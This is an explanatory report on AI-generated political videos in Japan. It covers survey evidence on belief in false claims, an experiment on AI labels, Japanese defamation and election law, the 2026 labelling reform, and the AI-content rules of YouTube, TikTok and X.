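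Even as a measure of belief in rumours, the figure has two weaknesses. People may remember a claim better if they believed it, which would inflate the figure. Every claim in the survey was also false, so the result can't be used to distinguish people who believe almost anything from people who usually judge claims correctly but believed these ones.

The internal affairs ministry put a similar question to 2,820 people in spring 2025. According to *偽・誤情報を信じた人 47.7％に 総務省調査結果* (2025) ("47.7 percent believed false information, ministry survey finds"), respondents judged the claim correct or probably correct 47.7 percent of the time, and wrong or probably wrong 26.7 percent of the time. These results are not evidence of progress since 2024, because the ministry changed the answer choices.

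*Voters* (2026), the magazine of Japan's Association for Promoting Fair Elections, prints the results of Morihiro Ogasawara's survey after the February election for all five false claims. Respondents reported 1,585 encounters with the claims and believed them in 1,267 cases, or 79.9 percent, so the "80 percent" in the news was also a share of encounters. Of all respondents, 45.9 percent believed at least one claim, which is about nine in ten of those who had encountered any. The claim about foreigners and condominium prices had reached 44.0 percent of respondents. Jiji Press reported around a quarter, but only 44.0 percent fits the total number of encounters.

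### Can people recognise AI video?

Professional fact-checkers are pessimistic. In an article for the same magazine, Furuta of the Japan Fact-check Center recalls watching social media clips of air strikes on Iran and concluding that it was no longer possible to tell which were real. Furuta writes that a few years ago, a blurred outline around the face or odd mouth movements usually gave a fake away. Now the lighting, the rhythm of blinking and the small changes in the voice's pitch are often right too.

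Furuta also reports that 16 of the 96 fact-checks Japanese organisations published during the February campaign concerned suspected AI material, compared with one in the upper house election of July 2025. These counts depend partly on what fact-checkers chose to check, and they don't measure how many viewers were fooled.

In a Yomiuri Shimbun poll that autumn, 91 percent of respondents said they feared manipulation by AI-generated false information (Ziegler 2026, *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen*). This doesn't measure how many people are fooled, because people who spot fakes may still worry that others won't, and those who are fooled may not notice or worry.

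Confidence is an equally poor guide to who can spot false claims. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared people's habits with their answers on the 15 claims, controlling for age, education, media use and other factors. Respondents who rated their own critical thinking more highly were less likely to call a false claim wrong. Scores on a test of critical thinking made no clear difference. Yamaguchi therefore advises teachers not to tell people that knowing a few tricks will keep them safe.

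Some habits were associated with better judgment. People who usually follow links and check where information comes from were 4.9 percentage points more likely to recognise a claim as wrong, and people who run image searches were 2.7 points more likely. These differences are sizeable, since respondents recognised only 14.5 percent of the claims they met as wrong. People who read comments to see what others think were 2.8 points less likely to recognise a claim as wrong. These are correlations, and careful people may have several good habits at once. But they suggest that checking the source works better than examining the picture. Advice to check the source is also likely to stay useful longer than tips about blinking, as fakes improve.

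None of these surveys tested how well people recognise AI videos of politicians. A proper test would show viewers both real and AI-made clips, then count the fakes they believed and the real clips they rejected. Without the second count, a person who dismissed every clip as fake would get a perfect score.

Satire has been studied even less. Yamaguchi and colleagues' definition of misinformation includes satire that people take seriously, but their results don't show how often that happened. To find out, researchers could show one group a comic clip on its original channel and another group the same clip reposted elsewhere without context, then ask both whether the event happened. The experiment would also measure how much context matters, which anyone applying the tests for parody now has to guess.

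AI videos can also affect viewers who know they are fake. News Arena India gives the example of an AI video that Trump posted of himself in a crown, dropping excrement on protesters from a fighter jet. He probably did not expect anyone to think the flight had happened, but the video still expressed contempt and gave his followers an in-joke. A survey that measured only whether viewers believed the event took place would miss these effects.

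### An experiment with labels

The best Japanese evidence on labels comes from *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* ("Research on the circulation of false information and how people perceive it in the age of generative AI"), which Yuya Shibuya's group at the University of Tokyo published in March 2026. The group analysed answers from 5,443 social media users, with 1,285 in Japan and roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Germany, France and Indonesia.

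The researchers took four false and four accurate headlines from fact-checkers' articles and used two commercial AI services to turn them into short videos. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw a prominent message before and after each video stating that AI had made it. Another saw a small label in the bottom left corner, like those platforms use. The third saw no notice. Everyone rated each video's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 7.

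The analysis separates general suspicion from the ability to tell true from false. In simplified form, the group's model is:

rating = a + b × message + c × label + d × true + e × (message × true) + f × (label × true) + other factors

Each named term is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. A negative b means the message makes people trust false videos less. If the message lowers their trust in accurate videos by the same amount, e is zero, and people have become warier but no better at telling the two apart.

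The prominent message lowered the accuracy ratings, while the small label left them unchanged. Neither helped people distinguish accurate videos from false ones. The small label made people slightly more hesitant, raising the share who chose the middle answer by about 2 percentage points. For false videos, the middle answer was already the most common in every group, at 25 to 27 percent. Personality, attitudes to AI and a leaning towards conspiracy theories affected the ratings more than the design of the warning did. Japanese participants gave lower ratings than Americans overall.

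Few participants seem to have relied on the notices. When the researchers asked people to explain their judgments, only 33 of 7,580 answers referred to a label or message. Nine of the 33 came from the group that had seen no notice, mostly because people used "message" to mean the video's content. Only one of the 33 was in Japanese. People instead cited missing evidence, what they already knew and whether the tone seemed exaggerated.

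A label could work much better on the fake Kishida clip than on the videos in the experiment. AI had made all eight of those videos, so the notices gave no clue as to which headlines were accurate. With a deepfake, viewers need to know that the video was made with AI, because that means the politician never said the words. But they would have to notice the label and use it, and the experiment's results on this are discouraging.

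The group did not measure whether labels stop people from sharing, and lists this as an open question. The effect of labels would be limited in any case, because people also pass on false claims in conversation, where the listener doesn't see the label. Among people who had passed on a false claim in Yamaguchi and colleagues' survey, 48.1 percent had told family, friends or acquaintances in conversation, and 27.0 percent had reposted it on social media.

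### What general suspicion costs

A warning that lowers trust in everything helps people catch some fakes, but it also makes them doubt real material. Whether it does more good than harm depends mostly on how common fakes are.

Suppose people watch 10,000 political videos, of which 500 are deceptive fakes and 9,500 are genuine. Without help, they doubt 10 percent of the genuine videos and 30 percent of the fakes, which is close to the share of false claims that people rejected in the ministry's survey. A general warning about AI raises both rates by 10 percentage points. The Tokyo experiment found this pattern, but the size of the increase is assumed. For comparison, suppose people doubt 80 percent of fakes that carry a label.

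| | Fakes doubted (of 500) | Genuine videos doubted (of 9,500) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 150 | 950 |
| General warning | 200 | 1,900 |
| Label on every fake | 400 | 950 |
| Label on 30% of fakes | 225 | 950 |

With the general warning, viewers suspect 50 more fakes and 950 more genuine videos, or 19 genuine videos for every fake. If s is the share of fakes, this ratio is (1 − s) ÷ s, so it would fall to 4 if a fifth of the videos were fake and to 1 if half were. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting rates of 30 and 10 percent.

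The example extrapolates from the experiment, in which even the accurate videos were AI-made and nobody had to judge a genuine recording of a politician. Still, the arithmetic is a reason to prefer notices on particular videos to campaigns telling voters that they can't trust what they see.

### Platforms leave most AI posts unlabelled

The table's last row is closer to current practice than the one above it. An article from The Conversation, republished by News Arena India, describes an audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Indicator's researchers posted more than 500 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled less than a third. They often failed to label even posts made with their own AI tools, which should be the easiest to identify because the company produced the file.

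The audit did not include X, where the dancing party leaders and the invented street interviews spread in February 2026. It also tested only AI-made material, so it can't show how often platforms wrongly label real footage.

If only some fakes are labelled, viewers who get used to seeing labels may assume that a video without one is genuine. In the example, if people doubted only 15 percent of unlabelled fakes instead of 30, they would catch about 173 fakes instead of 225, hardly more than with no labels. Viewers might also trust real footage more, which would be a benefit. Nobody has measured either effect for Japanese political videos.

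Japan's new duty to label AI-made election material relies on makers to comply, and those most determined to deceive probably won't. A copied video can also lose its label, as happened with the street interviews.

### Real footage called fake

During the February campaign, a candidate posted a video of a large crowd at an election rally. X's chatbot Grok described the footage as AI-generated, but according to The Decoder, it was authentic.

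The Decoder presents the case as an example of the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake because convincing fakes exist. Once people know that AI can produce a realistic video of almost anything, someone who wants to discredit an embarrassing or impressive recording can call it AI-made without producing a fake or offering any evidence. Proving that the recording is real takes time, and many viewers won't wait.

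Strictly speaking, the Grok case did not involve a liar. The chatbot made a mistake, and there is no report of who asked it or whether a rival used the answer. But it supplied the verdict from an apparently neutral source that a liar would need. Trump had to make the accusation himself in 2024, when he claimed that authentic photographs of a Kamala Harris rally had been "AI'd".

Voters were already using Grok in this way. Komine and Hamada (2026), in *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election*, counted 4,700 posts in January that asked it about the election, many of them requesting fact-checks. Some of the answers were wrong. For example, Grok said it could confirm no specific achievements by one opposition candidate since the previous election, though the candidate had submitted a bill and a list of questions to the cabinet. Google's Gemini, asked about a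 Tokyo constituency, named four candidates, two of whom did not exist. Chatbots have improved since then, but a fluent answer about a video still doesn't mean the chatbot has examined it forensically.

Such doubts could spread well beyond one exchange on X. Ogasawara's survey covered a false claim that footage of an opposition rally was AI-made, though it is unclear whether this was the footage that Grok misjudged. According to the table in *Voters*, 11.8 percent of respondents had come across the claim, and 67.0 percent of those believed it, so roughly 8 percent of everyone surveyed thought that a real crowd was fake. The survey had no matching question about the dancing leaders or the street interviews, so its only result on AI video concerns people who were too suspicious.

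The survey also covered a similar false claim about government supporters that did not involve AI. It was that a photograph of the crowd at a Takaichi speech really showed the New Year's Eve countdown in Shibuya, a Tokyo entertainment district. Fewer people had come across this claim, 5.9 percent, but 65.1 percent of them believed it. Crowds are an obvious target for such claims because their size suggests popularity and few viewers were there to check.

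Trump has since faced the same suspicion. In March 2026 a post on Threads claimed that AI had created the people behind him at a rally in Hebron, Kentucky, because they did not appear on the phones that audience members were holding up. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that the phones were filming from a different angle from the television camera and showed the white wall above the crowd. The accuser had looked closely at the video, as media-literacy guides often recommend, and had found a real discrepancy, but reached the wrong conclusion because they started by assuming that something was fake.

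Shibuya's group sees a related danger in attacks on sources. It collected about 3.4 million Japanese posts on X from October and November 2025 and found that discrediting the source was the most common manipulation technique. The group worries that people who have learned to distrust a source will also reject accurate information from it. The finding is less surprising given the search terms, which included "fake news", "hoax" and *masugomi*, an insult that combines the Japanese words for mass media and rubbish. Posts containing those words were likely to attack somebody's credibility. Most of the posts about generative AI had little to do with false information, and the largest groups included arguments about AI and illustration.

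## What do Japanese law and platform rules allow?

When Aoyama and others began posting in July 2025, Japan had no law specifically about AI-made videos of politicians. Then as now, making a comic video of a politician was legal, but a maker could break several older laws, depending on what the video showed, whose material it used and whether the maker wanted a candidate to lose votes. From March 2027, people who distribute certain AI-made election material will also have to label it.

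### The laws that already applied

| Law or right | What the other side must prove | Who can act | Maximum criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement (Public Offices Election Law, Article 235) | The maker knowingly published a false or distorted claim about a candidate, or someone planning to run, to stop that person from winning | Prosecutors, even without a complaint from the candidate | 4 years in prison or ¥1 million |
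| Defamation (Penal Code, Article 230) | The maker publicly alleged a fact that harms someone's reputation | Prosecutors, if the victim complains; the victim can also sue | 3 years or ¥500,000 |
| Insult (Penal Code, Article 231) | The maker publicly insulted someone without alleging a fact | As for defamation | 1 year or ¥300,000 |
| Portrait right | The use of a person's appearance goes beyond what that person should have to tolerate | The person shown, by suing | None |
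| Publicity right | The use aims solely to exploit a famous person's power to attract customers | The famous person, by suing | None |
| Copyright | The maker used a protected work without permission, and no exception applies | The rights holder, by suing; prosecutors, usually after a complaint | 10 years, ¥10 million or both |

The false-statement offence is the only one written specifically for elections. Anyone can report a suspected case to the police, and a conviction normally also suspends the offender's right to vote and to stand for office.

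The aim of stopping a candidate from winning is usually the hardest element to prove. The man behind the 2023 Kishida video said he wanted to make people laugh, and no national election was under way at the time. Someone who posts fakes only for advertising money has a similar defence, even if the videos harm a candidate more than a committed opponent's would.

Article 235 also has a lighter offence for false statements that help a candidate, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison or a ¥300,000 fine. It covers only a few subjects, such as the candidate's career, party membership and endorsements. The invented street interviews from February 2026 resemble endorsements, but it is unclear whether the imaginary support of unnamed women counts, and there is no known case on this question.

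The election law doesn't cover the LDP's leadership race, which is an internal party vote. The smear videos that Takaichi's team allegedly commissioned against Koizumi and Hayashi in 2025 would therefore fall outside Article 235, whoever ordered them. Koizumi and Hayashi would have to rely on the laws against defamation or insult.

### Defamation and insult

Japanese law distinguishes defamation from insult by whether the video alleges a fact. A fake clip in which a politician confesses to taking bribes does, while a video that merely calls the politician incapable does not but could still be an insult. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1956, Japanese judges have considered how an ordinary reader would understand a publication, which is similar to the American test of what a reasonable viewer would believe. An obviously absurd scene is therefore unlikely to count as an allegation of fact.

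Even a true statement can be defamatory in Japan, but if it concerns a candidate or public official, the accused can escape punishment by proving it true. That defence doesn't help someone who invented the statement. A person who reposts a fake may have a better defence, because the Supreme Court accepted in 1969 that an honest mistake based on reliable material is not a crime. Having seen the fake on X would probably not meet that standard.

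Prosecutors can charge either offence only if the victim files a complaint within six months of learning who was responsible. If the victim is a foreign president, a representative of that country files the complaint under the Penal Code.

In 2022, the Diet raised the maximum penalty for insult, which had been less than 30 days' detention or a fine of less than ¥10,000. Critics worried that politicians would use the tougher law against people who mocked them, so the Diet also required a review, after three years, of the law's effect on free expression.

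Police have already used defamation law against deepfakes. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested two men on suspicion of defamation and copyright infringement after they had put actresses' faces into pornographic videos.

Politicians can also sue for damages or ask a court to stop publication. In a 1986 case about a magazine article attacking a prospective candidate for governor of Hokkaido, the Supreme Court ruled that a court may block such an article in advance only if it is clearly untrue or clearly not in the public interest, and if the victim faces serious harm that would be very hard to repair. Under that test, a court could block a convincing fake confession just before polling day, but almost certainly not a comic song.

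### Faces, voices and borrowed footage

The general portrait and publicity rights come from court decisions, not statute. In a 2005 portrait right case over a magazine's publication of a secretly taken photograph and courtroom sketches of a defendant, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the person's position, the purpose and manner of the use, and the need for it. A prime minister has to tolerate more use of their image than a private citizen does.

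The court also treated drawings differently from photographs, because readers understand that a drawing reflects the artist's view and skill. It still found one sketch of the defendant in handcuffs unlawful. A realistic AI-made video is probably closer to a photograph, since viewers may not realise it was invented. There is no known Supreme Court ruling on such a video.

The publicity right mainly protects people whose likeness helps sell products. In 2012 the pop duo Pink Lady lost a case against a magazine that had illustrated an article about dieting with old photographs of them. The Supreme Court limited the right to uses such as selling the likeness itself, putting it on goods or using it to advertise goods. Political comedy rarely falls into these categories, but a fake video of the prime minister recommending an investment scheme would.

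Copyright may be a greater risk for hobbyists, because Japan has no general exception for parody. Its quotation exception covers only fair and justified use, and altered clips often don't qualify. Authors can also object to changes made to their work against their will.

Japanese copyright law lets anyone reuse the words of a political speech given in public, except to compile a collection of one speaker's work. This exception does not cover television footage of the speech. A clip maker who films a rally on a phone therefore takes much less legal risk than one who reuses a broadcaster's footage, as the maker of the Kishida video did.

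### Getting a video removed

Suing an anonymous maker is slow because the victim first has to ask a court to order the platform, and often the internet provider too, to reveal who posted the video. A candidate with ten days left before the vote will usually care more about getting the video removed.

A platform that receives such a request can face claims from both sides. An industry guide to candidates' removal requests (2025) explains that the person who posted the material may sue if the platform deletes it, and the candidate may sue if the platform does nothing. The Information Distribution Platform Law reduces the first risk for allegedly defamatory campaign material:

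1. The candidate identifies the post and explains why it is defamatory.
2. If the post lacks the contact details that election law requires, the platform can remove it at once without owing its author damages.
3. Otherwise the platform asks the author for consent. If the author does not object within two days, the platform can remove the post with the same protection. Outside campaigns the usual period is seven days.

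These rules allow removal but don't require it. Since April 2025 the largest platforms have had to provide a way to request removal, employ people qualified to assess requests, and normally reply within a week. According to an internal affairs ministry outline of the law (2024), they must also publish their criteria and tell the author when they remove a post.

Google, LY Corporation (the operator of Line and Yahoo! Japan), Meta, TikTok and X still disagree about what to remove. In October 2026, they gave a ministry panel written answers about defamatory posts. Akinai (2026), in *名誉毀損の削除、SNS大手5社の答えに差* ("Five big social media companies differ on removing defamation"), reports that X referred to the judgment of the courts. If X waits for a ruling, its decision may come well after the election.

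### How the 2026 reform passed

On 27 May 2026, the ruling and opposition parties agreed on the outline of new rules. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections* (2026), they wanted labels on AI-made campaign pictures and videos that people might mistake for real ones, but not on material that was clearly AI-made. The parties had not yet decided whether to punish people who broke the rules.

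A lower house committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The full chamber passed it the next day (Jiji Press, *Japan Lower House OKs Bills to Regulate Social Media in Elections*), and the upper house passed it into law on 13 July (Jiji Press, *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation*).

Most of the reform takes effect on 1 March 2027. Under the enacted text, the new election rules apply only to elections officially announced on or after that day. The first major elections they cover will be the local elections of spring 2027. Prefectures and the largest cities vote on 11 April and other municipalities on 25 April, according to 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site.

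The reform will also let ordinary voters campaign by email. Until now, only candidates and parties could do so, under special rules that the new law abolishes.

### What needs a label

The new Article 142-5 of the Public Offices Election Law applies to anyone who distributes certain AI-made or AI-altered pictures or videos over the internet. They must make sure that the viewer's screen correctly shows that AI made or altered the material. The duty covers two kinds of election material:

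- Material that someone uses to campaign for a candidate or party.
- Material that someone uses to try to stop a candidate from winning, if they distribute it between the official start of the campaign and polling day.

The law keeps the exemption in the May agreement but changes its wording. It exempts AI-made material if there is no risk that people will mistake it for real footage, and it adds an exemption for alterations that are minor by ordinary standards. The internal affairs ministry's outline gives illustrations and animation as examples of material that needs no label.

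A realistic video of an absurd event is harder to classify than these examples. One reading is that it needs no label because nobody could think a camera recorded the event. The other is that it needs one because it looks filmed and a few viewers may believe it. The altered broadcast of the dancing party leaders, for example, would fool few viewers, but politicians do film silly stunts, so the risk is hard to rule out. Someone using such a video to campaign would be wise to label it.

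The law also doesn't specify the wording, size or position of the label. Akinai (2026) reports in *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案* ("Draft guideline recommends election misinformation measures to large social media companies") that experts on a ministry study group have pointed this out. Akinai contrasts Japan with the American state of Utah, which specifies the wording and requires embedded data about the file's origin. Japan's rule may be easier for comedy to follow because a short caption could satisfy it, which was often not true of the California law in Kohls v. Bonta. But makers don't know how small a label can be, and in the Tokyo experiment, small labels did little to change what people believed.

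The duty applies to anyone who distributes the material, as well as to its maker. Under this wording, someone who removed the AI notice from the street interviews and reposted them to support Takaichi would have to add a new notice.

The label duty also leaves large gaps. It depends on how someone uses a video, so a comic clip that isn't part of an effort to elect or defeat anyone seems to fall outside it. That is good for hobbyists, but the operator of a channel that posts convincing fakes purely for views could argue that those videos fall outside it too.

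The text mentions pictures and video but not sound. A cloned-voice recording, like the one a Constitutional Democrat complained about in July 2025, may therefore need no label if it comes without AI-made pictures.

The duty does not cover printed material either. Kobe Shimbun reported that four posters in a November 2026 city council by-election in Amagasaki, near Osaka, used faces that appeared to be AI-made, at least one of which looked nothing like the candidate. The local election commission told Kansai Television that it could not order the removal of an unsuitable picture because of freedom of expression.

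### Are there penalties?

There is no penalty for leaving off the label. The ministry's comparison of the old and new texts shows that the reform added no penalties to the election law. The reform also deleted three penalties connected with the old email rules.

Under the reform, internet users also have a duty not to harm the fairness of an election by publishing false or distorted claims about candidates. This duty is wider than Article 235 because it doesn't require an intention to defeat anyone, but it has no penalty of its own. Before the reform, users had only a general duty to try to use the internet properly and avoid vicious abuse of candidates.

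A missing AI label also does little to speed up removal, because the fast removal procedure for candidates depends on whether a post shows its author's contact details, and the new law does not extend it to unlabelled posts. An unlabelled fake can still be a crime under the older laws, but not because it lacks a label.

So the duty is likely to work best on people who already want to obey the law, such as candidates, parties and careful supporters. It may still help fact-checkers and platforms, which can point to a clear breach without proving what the distributor intended.

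### What the platforms must do

The revised Information Distribution Platform Law requires large companies to take steps to reduce the harm that illegal, false, distorted or otherwise damaging information does to the fairness of elections. They must report on those steps once a year, and the steps can vary with the service.

The duty applies to companies designated by the internal affairs minister. The minister designated the first nine in 2025, including Google, Meta, TikTok, X and Dwango, which runs Niconico. INTERNET Watch's *総務省、「pixiv」「note」など情プラ法の「大規模プラットフォーム事業者」に追加、誹謗中傷への迅速な対応など求める* (2026) reports four additions on 31 August 2026, including the operators of the art site pixiv and the publishing site note. These additions bring the total to 13 companies.

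On 23 October the ministry published a draft guideline with nine groups of recommended measures. As Akinai describes them, several could affect makers of AI videos directly:

- **AI material:** Give users an easy way to label it, detect harmful unlabelled examples and warn viewers about them.
- **Money:** Check more strictly who can earn from posts, show which accounts are eligible, and stop payments where necessary.
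- **Identity:** Show whether the platform has verified an account holder's identity and which country or region the account is in.
- **Ranking:** Give prominence to official election information, push false claims down, and attach warnings to posts that fact-checkers consider probably false.
- **Artificial spread:** Detect mass posting by software or large numbers of devices, then suspend the accounts or delete the posts.

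The last item closely matches the smartphone operation that *Shukan Bunshun* described. The item on money may matter more, because money is why some people make political videos at all. Channel owners who expect to earn nothing during a campaign have less reason to invent outrageous stories about candidates.

The other measures concern staffing, removals under a platform's own terms, cooperation with election authorities, and research. Companies choose which measures to adopt. The guideline does not require them to remove any particular post and warns against removal when a milder step would be enough.

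Penalties apply only to failures of reporting and disclosure, so a company that takes weak measures but describes them accurately faces none. A company that ignores the minister's request for a report, or files a false one, faces a fine of up to ¥500,000. If a company fails to publish its annual account, the minister can recommend a correction and then order one. Disobeying the order can bring the person responsible up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million, and the company a fine of up to ¥100 million.

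The public comment period closed on 24 November. No final guideline is known to have appeared by early December, so the details may still change before March.

### The argument over free speech

The Diet kept the rules mild largely out of concern for free expression. When the lower house committee voted, the LDP's Ichiro Aisawa said that platforms would decide for themselves what to do and would face no penalties for their choice, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Centre. Hiromasa Nakano of the Centrist Reform Alliance stressed that the bill did not directly oblige platforms to remove individual posts.

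This caution is reasonable, because if the government could fine a company for leaving up a false video, the company's safest course would be to delete anything doubtful, including satire. The draft guideline even omits examples of harmful posts, because companies might treat them as a list of things to delete. In a September interview with Toyo Keizai, Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the internal affairs minister, said the government cannot declare a claim to be misinformation. Hayashi had more reason than most to want that power, because he was allegedly a target of the 2025 smear videos.

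But vague duties can also discourage lawful speech. The new law does not define when a joke "distorts" a fact, and a platform may decide doubtful cases against satirists if that makes its annual report look better. To limit this, the draft recommends that companies not discriminate between opinions without good reason, publish their criteria, and explain decisions to the people affected. These recommendations are not binding, but the law already requires platforms to notify people whose posts they remove.

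Others think the reform is too weak. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) notes that Japanese media questioned the reform's effectiveness because Japan, unlike the EU, won't be able to punish non-compliance. Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University who sits on a ministry study group, told J-CAST that election commissions, the police and platforms needed a framework for working together.

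Furuta (2026) of the Japan Fact-check Center raises a different objection in *SNS規制は効くのか* ("Do social media rules work?"). Furuta broadly supports the draft guideline but argues that nobody outside the companies will be able to check its results. A platform can count the channels it has stopped paying, but that count doesn't measure whether voters saw fewer false videos.

Furuta's example is the 2026 election for governor of Okinawa. Regional newspapers and a researcher found 7,819 related videos on YouTube, with about 183 million total views. The two main candidates' official accounts drew only about 1.5 percent of those views. Of the 100 most-viewed videos, 60 were negative about one candidate, Denny Tamaki, and none about the other, Genta Koja. Without these data, Tamaki's supporters could only have said that YouTube felt hostile. The count included videos of every kind, not only AI fakes.

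Such studies are getting harder. TikTok told the ministry that its research tools are available in the United States, Europe and Brazil but not in Japan. X pointed to its Community Notes data and paid access. Limited access to data is probably the most useful criticism of the reform, because better access would help both those who think the reform restricts too much speech and those who think it does too little.

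### What YouTube, TikTok and X require

The platforms' own rules apply all year, whether or not a video is part of a campaign. For most creators, these rules matter more than the election law.

In March 2024, YouTube introduced a disclosure rule that requires creators to tick a box when they upload realistic material that AI or other software has generated or significantly altered. This includes videos that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not, altered recordings of real events, and realistic scenes that never happened. YouTube then adds a label to the description, and for sensitive subjects such as elections it can put a more prominent one on the video itself.

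YouTube does not require makers to disclose clearly unrealistic material, such as animation or a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. They also need not disclose minor edits, such as colour correction, or the use of AI to help write a script. If a maker fails to disclose when required, YouTube can add a label itself, and makers who repeatedly break the rule risk losing videos or their advertising income. These measures give the rule more force than Japan's label duty, at least against people who make videos for money.

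YouTube may remove a video even if its creator has disclosed the use of AI. People whose face or voice has been imitated with AI can request removal under YouTube's privacy rules. YouTube considers, among other things, whether the video is realistic, labelled or a parody, and whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a candidate.

YouTube has also built a tool that helps people find such videos. In March 2026 it opened a trial to a group of government officials, political candidates and journalists. Participants prove their identity and provide a recording of their face. The software searches uploads for possible matches, and participants can then request removal. YouTube decides each request separately and allows for parody and political criticism. The tool was designed to match faces, so it could miss a convincing imitation of a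 voice. It is unclear how many Japanese politicians, if any, have joined.

TikTok also requires labels on realistic AI-made pictures, sound and video. It is stricter than YouTube about some political content, and it bans some AI material even if it is labeled, such as misleading material that imitates an authoritative news source or shows a public figure making a political endorsement they never made.

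X was the most permissive of the three in early 2026. It did not generally require makers to label AI videos, but it could label or remove manipulated media likely to deceive people and cause serious harm or widespread confusion. It allowed satire that did not cause significant confusion. The two best-known fakes of the February election spread on X, but its looser rules may not be the reason, since many Japanese users discuss politics there.

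### Two videos under the same rules

Suppose two AI-made videos appear on YouTube during a campaign for governor in April 2027. In one, two foreign presidents with realistic faces sing a newly generated song about peace. In the other, a candidate appears to announce that she will close the prefecture's hospitals, which she never said. The person who posted this video supports her opponent, knows the speech is false and has not labeled it.

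| Rule | Comic song | Fake speech |
|---|---|---|
| False-statement offence | Does not apply, because neither president is a candidate | Very likely applies |
| Defamation | Very unlikely, because the song alleges nothing believable | Possible if the announcement harms her reputation |
| Insult | Unlikely unless the lyrics are abusive | Unlikely, because the video alleges a fact |
| Portrait right | Weak claim | Strong claim |
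| Publicity right | Weak claim unless the video sells something | Weak claim |
| Copyright | Depends on the pictures and how close the song is to an existing one | Depends on the footage |
| Japan's label duty | Does not apply unless someone uses the song to campaign | Applies, but without a penalty |
| YouTube's disclosure rule | Probably applies | Applies |
| Removal by YouTube | Unlikely | Likely if the candidate asks |
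| TikTok's rules | Label needed | Label needed, and removal possible |
| X's rules | Probably allowed | Label or removal possible |

YouTube probably requires disclosure even for the harmless video of a presidential duet. Its rule covers realistic pictures of real people doing things they did not do, and two men singing on a stage is physically possible, even if a duet between presidents is very unlikely. Ticking the disclosure box takes the maker little effort, and the singing is still funny with a label in the description.

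Labeling the fake speech would satisfy the new election rule but might not satisfy Article 235. If a large caption stated throughout that the candidate never said these words, prosecutors would struggle to show that the video made a false claim about her. A tiny "AI" in one corner might not protect the creator, because parties also use AI for ordinary campaign videos, and viewers might assume that the pictures were artificial but the policy was real.

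The candidate's best option would be to report the video to YouTube immediately and publish a denial. If the post has no contact details, YouTube can remove it without waiting for the uploader to reply. A prosecution might eventually punish the uploader, but the campaign lasts only 17 days.
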